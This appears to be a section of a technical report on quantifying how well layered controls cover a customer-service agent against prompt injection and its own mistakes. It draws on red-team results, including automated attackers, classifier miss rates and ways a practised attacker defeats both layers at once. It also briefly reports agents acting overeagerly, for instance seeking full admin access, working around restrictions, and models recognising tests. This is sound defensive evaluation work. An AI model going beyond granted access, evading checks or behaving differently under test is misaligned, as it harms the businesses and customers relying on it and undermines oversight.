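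## Measuring coverage of each family and combining controls

Monitoring usually reveals a leak only after the first customer's data has gone, so the retailer wants to know beforehand how much harm its controls will let through. It can't use one miss rate for both families of risk, because an attacker whose first email fails can rewrite it and try again, while an agent that confuses two customers does so without trying to evade the controls. For the agent's mistakes, the retailer needs to know how often they happen in a normal week and how much damage they cause.

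### Different tests for attacks and for misbehaviour

To measure coverage of attacks, the retailer hires testers, tells them how its controls work, and asks them to make the agent leak a planted order history. Testers get a fixed number of tries at each scenario (one goal in one setting, such as an instruction in an attached invoice). The retailer should report the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked. The number of tries should match how many a real attacker could make before being stopped. If the retailer's alerts would stop somebody after 20 suspicious emails, testers should get about 20 tries. They should also get time to practise on a rented copy of the supplier's model, since a real attacker could do the same without the retailer being able to notice or slow it.

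To measure misbehaviour, the retailer picks ordinary conversations at random, and staff compare what the agent did with the order record. The retailer then reports the number of harmful actions per 1,000 conversations at each level of severity. Staged tasks are a poor substitute because they contain only the mistakes their author thought of, and few authors would think of a mother and daughter with the same surname at the same address. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so an agent that behaves well on a staged task may not behave well with customers.

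### Success rates after repeated attempts

Retries help an attacker a great deal. The table sets the rates that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark beside Gray Swan's results for an older model, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 100 attempts, if each had the same independent chance |
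|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | Not given | 5–6% | About 10% |

The last column comes from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate of one attempt and n is the number of attempts. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded much less often than the formula predicts. They probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so the later attempts fell mostly on the hard scenarios. For Opus 4.7, the gap may be due to rounding, because a true rate of 0.06% would produce about 6% after 100 attempts. Either way, the retailer can't calculate the rate after 100 attempts from the rate after one, so it has to run the attempts.

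Anthropic has since dropped the benchmark it used for Opus 4.7. Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the results no longer distinguished between them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. On the replacement, also from Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 4.8% for Opus 5 in September. The September version had nine more scenarios and about 670 more attacks, and an older model answered some of the requests, as happens in Anthropic's products. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the set of attacks, and it can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

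Both benchmarks replay attacks that people wrote earlier. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that improves its attacks through search and training. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. It later built a stronger version, with longer training on more varied attacks. These are the results for Fable 5.1, with and without the probes that scan what tools return:

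| Attacker | Probes | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Shade | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Older Shade | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

With the probes on, the older attacker failed in 98% of its attempts but still broke 45% of the scenarios. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it then attacks, and real attackers seldom get to do that or make 200 attempts. The retailer's attackers are somewhere in between, since they can rent the model and practise on it but don't know the agent's instructions or tools.

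### Two outside tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The three sets of attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo shared a batch of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then repeated the test on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

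Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one missed about 8% (roughly 6% plus 1.8%). So the repair improved detection of new attacks too. Anthropic doesn't report how the repair affected false alarms. It warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. For the same reason, the exercise gives little information about honest mistakes.

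Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer, and 19.03% of the time without it.

The result is good news for users of those Claude models, but it is weak evidence for auto mode. Trajectory Labs also ran the models without auto mode or any other added safeguard, and Anthropic reports that the attacks then succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average. That would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and running one scenario ten times does not test an attacker who changes the text after each failure. Codex's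 reviewer had many more attacks to stop in this test, and it cut the number of successes from about 137 to 42.

### What no successes in 720 attempts can rule out

A run of failures puts an upper limit on the true success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

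$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of a scenario share the same attack, task and tools. If they always end the same way, the test contains only 72 independent results and the bound is about 4%. For an even chance of success, an attacker would need about 167 different attempts at 0.4% and 17 at 4%.

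The true figure is probably between the two, because successes tend to cluster in the same scenarios. In a browser test in the Fable 5.1 system card, 110 scenarios were run ten times each without safeguards, and 29 attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, those successes would have fallen in about 26 scenarios, but they fell in only 10. A cautious buyer should therefore use 4%.

Even that bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the set. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later succeeded against auto mode with an attack that was not in the set.

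### How often ordinary work goes wrong

Auto mode's classifier missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions, or 17%. With so few cases the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for a share p̂ of n cases, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The interval for nine out of 52 runs from about 9% to 30%. Narrowing it to five percentage points either way would take about 220 cases. The 1,000 artificial data leaks give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but for a different quantity.

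The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic also used its set of real overeager actions to choose the classifier's inputs and tune its first stage. A classifier usually does somewhat better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones, so 17% may be optimistic. Apollo avoided this problem by keeping some of its attacks out of tuning. The retailer should do the same with its own mistakes, for instance by setting aside every third misdirected refund until the check is final.

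The number of events a control misses depends on how often they occur as well as on its miss rate. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal traffic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). If the retailer's agent handled 60 conversations an hour with ten outputs in each, it would produce 14,400 outputs a day, and a rate just under 0.01% would mean one or two such events every day. The retailer can't assume that its own rate is similar, because most of Anthropic's traffic is nothing like customer service and monitoring counts only the events it detects.

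Rare behaviour is hard to find in advance. By the 3/n rule, the retailer would have to examine 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. Live traffic produces that many in about two days. A staged test of 500 conversations, with 5,000 outputs, would probably miss it. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test investigations to describe well. It also notes that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the recent cases of Claude models reaching beyond their test environments.

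Severity needs its own scale, because a count of failures doesn't show how serious each one was. Anthropic says that auto mode blocked an action inside the company that would have given an agent full administrative control of a cloud account when the user had asked for read-only access to billing. Another blocked action would have killed processes in roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of containers) and destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic graded real sessions on a scale where 0 is a reversible change to a scratch file, 7 is the deletion of rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as a leak of all its source code.

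The retailer could rate a wrong promise that staff correct within the hour as 1, a £60 refund to a stranger as 3, one customer's leaked order history as 7 and a leak of the whole customer database as 10. Anthropic also graded how explicitly the user had asked for each action, but the retailer should instead grade whether the refund policy allowed the action.

To find the misses, staff have to review what the action check allowed. Suppose that in a month it allows 5,000 refunds and correctly blocks 60. Staff examine a random sample of 300 allowed refunds and find three bad ones, or 1%. That suggests the check missed about 50 bad refunds among the 5,000. Adding the 60 it blocked makes 110 bad refunds in total, so the miss rate is about 45%. The interval around three in 300 runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 22% to 71%. Even this rough estimate is enough to show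 that the retailer's check performs worse on refunds than Anthropic's did on code.

### Alarms when dangerous actions are rare

Random sampling works for refunds because perhaps one or two in a hundred are bad. Dangerous actions by a coding agent are far rarer. Suppose 10 of 100,000 actions are dangerous and the classifier has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
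|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Blocked | 8.3 | 400 | 408 |
| Allowed | 1.7 | 99,590 | 99,592 |

The classifier performs well, stopping eight out of ten dangerous actions, but only about 2% of its blocks are correct. A reviewer will find about 48 false alarms for each correct block and may stop reading the blocked actions. Because the harm is so rare, finding ten misses by random sampling would mean checking nearly 600,000 allowed actions. The retailer instead has to plant test cases, such as a fake password in an order note on a test account, and count how many the classifier catches.

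During an attack, the same check's blocks are much more likely to be correct. If 1,000 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, about 68% of the blocks would be correct. Staff should therefore take a cluster of blocks more seriously than the same number spread over a month.

The number of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm a check prevents. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its auto mode sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of harmless sessions would also include a block if sessions averaged about 26 actions. The classifier may well have stopped something serious, but someone would have to read the blocked actions to find out.

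### An input screen followed by an action check

The retailer scans attachments for hidden instructions and also checks each action the agent proposes. Suppose the input screen misses 10% of hidden instructions (an assumed figure) and blocks the rest, the agent obeys every instruction that reaches it, and the action check misses 17%. The second column below covers overeager actions, which begin with harmless emails:

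| | Hidden instructions | Overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pass the input screen | 100 | 1,000 |
| Also pass the action check, if failures are independent | 17 | 170 |
| Also pass the action check, if failures coincide | 100 | 170 |

If the two controls fail independently, 10% × 17% = 1.7% of the hidden instructions get through. If the action check fails on exactly the instructions that the screen missed, all 100 get through, or 10%. The general rule is

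$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{screen misses}) \times P(\text{check misses} \mid \text{screen missed})$$

The last factor can be as high as 100%, so the total is only guaranteed not to exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. Overeager actions still pass at 17%, because there is no hostile text for the screen to find.

The 17% miss rate comes from overeager actions, and the check may do better against attackers. If we instead use its 5.7% miss rate on artificial data leaks, the combined miss rate would be 0.6% if the controls failed independently and 5.7% at worst.

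Anthropic argues in the Opus 5 card that auto mode's two layers fail independently, since the probes act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions. This is partly right, because the classifier never receives the results of tools, so a sentence in a web page can't fool both layers directly. But that removes only one cause of joint failure. A hidden line that asks for "details of the recent order" looks like a customer's request, so the probes may miss it, and the lookup that follows looks like ordinary service, so the classifier may miss that too. An attacker who can practise on both layers will also keep only the attacks that pass both. The layers may therefore fail independently on a random collection of attacks but not on the ones a practised attacker sends.

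A browser test in the same card supports the combination better than the Trajectory Labs result does, because the attacks worked when the safeguards were off. They succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of 1,290 attempts (about 406) without safeguards, and only once with auto mode on. Two independent layers with miss rates of 10% and 17% would have let through about seven of those 406. According to the Fable 5.1 card, testers developed the attacks for the September version of this test against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. Attackers who practised on auto mode itself would probably do better.

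To measure the overlap, the retailer can write 200 hidden instructions and run the screen on all of them, then separately make the agent obey all of them so that the action check is tested on every resulting action. Suppose the screen misses 20 (10%) and the check misses 34 (17%). If the failures were independent, both controls would miss three or four instructions, or about 1.7%. If both miss ten, the check misses half of what the screen misses, and 5% get through. Because that half is estimated from only 20 cases, its interval is wide (30% to 70%), but the result is enough to reject the 1.7% estimate.

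The overlap affects what the retailer should buy. Suppose it expects 50 hidden instructions and 200 overeager actions a year. It can afford either a better screen, which misses 5%, or a better action check, which misses 10%:

| | Hidden instructions that pass, if failures are independent | Hidden instructions that pass, if failures coincide | Overeager actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current controls | 0.85 | 5 | 34 |
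| Better screen | 0.43 | 2.5 | 34 |
| Better action check | 0.50 | 5 | 20 |

If the failures are independent, the better check is clearly the one to buy, because the better screen would be worth more only if a successful injection cost nearly 190 times as much as an overeager action. If the failures coincide, that threshold drops to about six times. A leaked order history could easily cost six times as much as a needless cancellation, so the retailer should measure how much the failures overlap before buying either.

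Hard limits also reduce overeager actions, but their benefit overlaps with the check's in the same way. Suppose the refund tool's customer-number rule stops 600 of 1,000 misdirected refunds, those where the customer had logged in. If the check misses 17% of the remaining 400, 68 get through. But those 400 involve guests with similar names, which are harder to catch, so they might include all 170 refunds that the check would miss among the original 1,000. Ji and colleagues measured a miss rate of 70.3% when permitted and forbidden targets looked alike. At that rate, 281 of the 400 would get through.

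False alarms also add up. If the screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless attachments and the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, about 5% of honest customers who attach a document will get at least one false alarm in a ten-action conversation.

### When one control weakens another

Most of the successful Shade attacks on Fable 5.1 came through another safeguard, a control against misuse that moved requests to a model that was easier to hijack. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In the coding test with the older Shade and no probes, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger Shade also had no successes in 2,826 requests against Fable 5.1 directly.

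The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the models. Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models, which may make it more effective against Opus 4.8, and the requests the classifier flagged may have carried the more aggressive attacks. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the fallback made no difference: attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs on Opus 4.8 and four of 5,471 on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

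The retailer similarly plans to move flagged conversations to a version of the agent that can't issue refunds. If that version runs on a cheaper model, an attacker may set off the flag on purpose to reach it. The testers should attack the fallback as well as the main agent, with every other control switched on.

### The retailer's table of controls

Each cell below shows what a group of controls does about a risk when the controls work. "Partly" means that a known kind of case gets past them.

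| Risk | Access rules and rate limits | Input screens | Limits on reach | Checks before effect | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments shaped to pass the classifier | Limit tries | Partly prevent: odd baskets | Nothing | Partly prevent: doubtful scores | Detects, sometimes months later |
| Instructions hidden in an email | Nothing | Partly prevent | Limit losses | Partly prevent | Detects after the first leak |
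| Copying the classifier | Limit tries | Nothing | Nothing | Limit what scores reveal | Detects partway |
| Coaxed refund | Limit tries | Nothing | Limit losses | Nothing, if the lie is plausible | Detects repeated claims |
| Shift after a new product line | Nothing | Prevent, while staff keep up | Limit lost sales | Partly prevent: doubtful scores | Detects |
| Invented refund policy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Partly prevent | Detects through complaints |
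| Refund to the wrong customer | Nothing | Nothing | Prevent for logged-in customers, limit for guests | Partly prevent | Detects the next day |
| Use of a found credential | Nothing | Prevent, if the filter recognises it | Prevent | Partly prevent | Detects the attempt |

An agent using a credential it finds is the best-covered risk. The filter would have to miss the password, the agent would have to reach a tool that accepts it, and the action check would have to allow its use. Even if the filter and the action check both failed, the lack of a network connection would stop the agent. Hidden instructions are the next best-covered risk, although the overlap between the screen and the action check has not yet been measured.

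The largest gap in the adversarial half is an ordinary basket bought with a stolen card. The screen gives the order a confident low score because it looks normal, so no control acts before the parcel ships, and no limit caps the loss as it does for refunds. If 30 such orders ship each week, each with £80 of goods, the retailer loses £2,400 a week and learns about most of it only after a month or more. The gaps shown by the empty cells in the row on copying make this worse, because a fraudster with a copy of the classifier can look for ordinary baskets at leisure. Holding first orders to a new address when they exceed a certain value would at least limit the loss.

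A first plausible lie about a torn coat also gets past everything, but the £200 cap makes it a smaller problem.

The invented policy is the weakest row in the behavioural half. Only the comparison with source documents acts before the customer reads the reply, so the whole row has the same miss rate as that check. If the agent drafts ten invented promises a day and the check catches eight, two customers a day receive a promise that the retailer may have to honour. The retailer could add a second layer by using ordinary code to insert the return deadline and refund conditions into replies word for word, which would leave the agent fewer promises to write.

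Misdirected refunds to guests come next, because preventing them depends on the rule that sends a case to staff when several orders match. If the lookup tool returns only the daughter's order, that rule doesn't trigger. Staff can test this cell in an afternoon by creating two guests with the same surname and postcode and asking for a refund as each.
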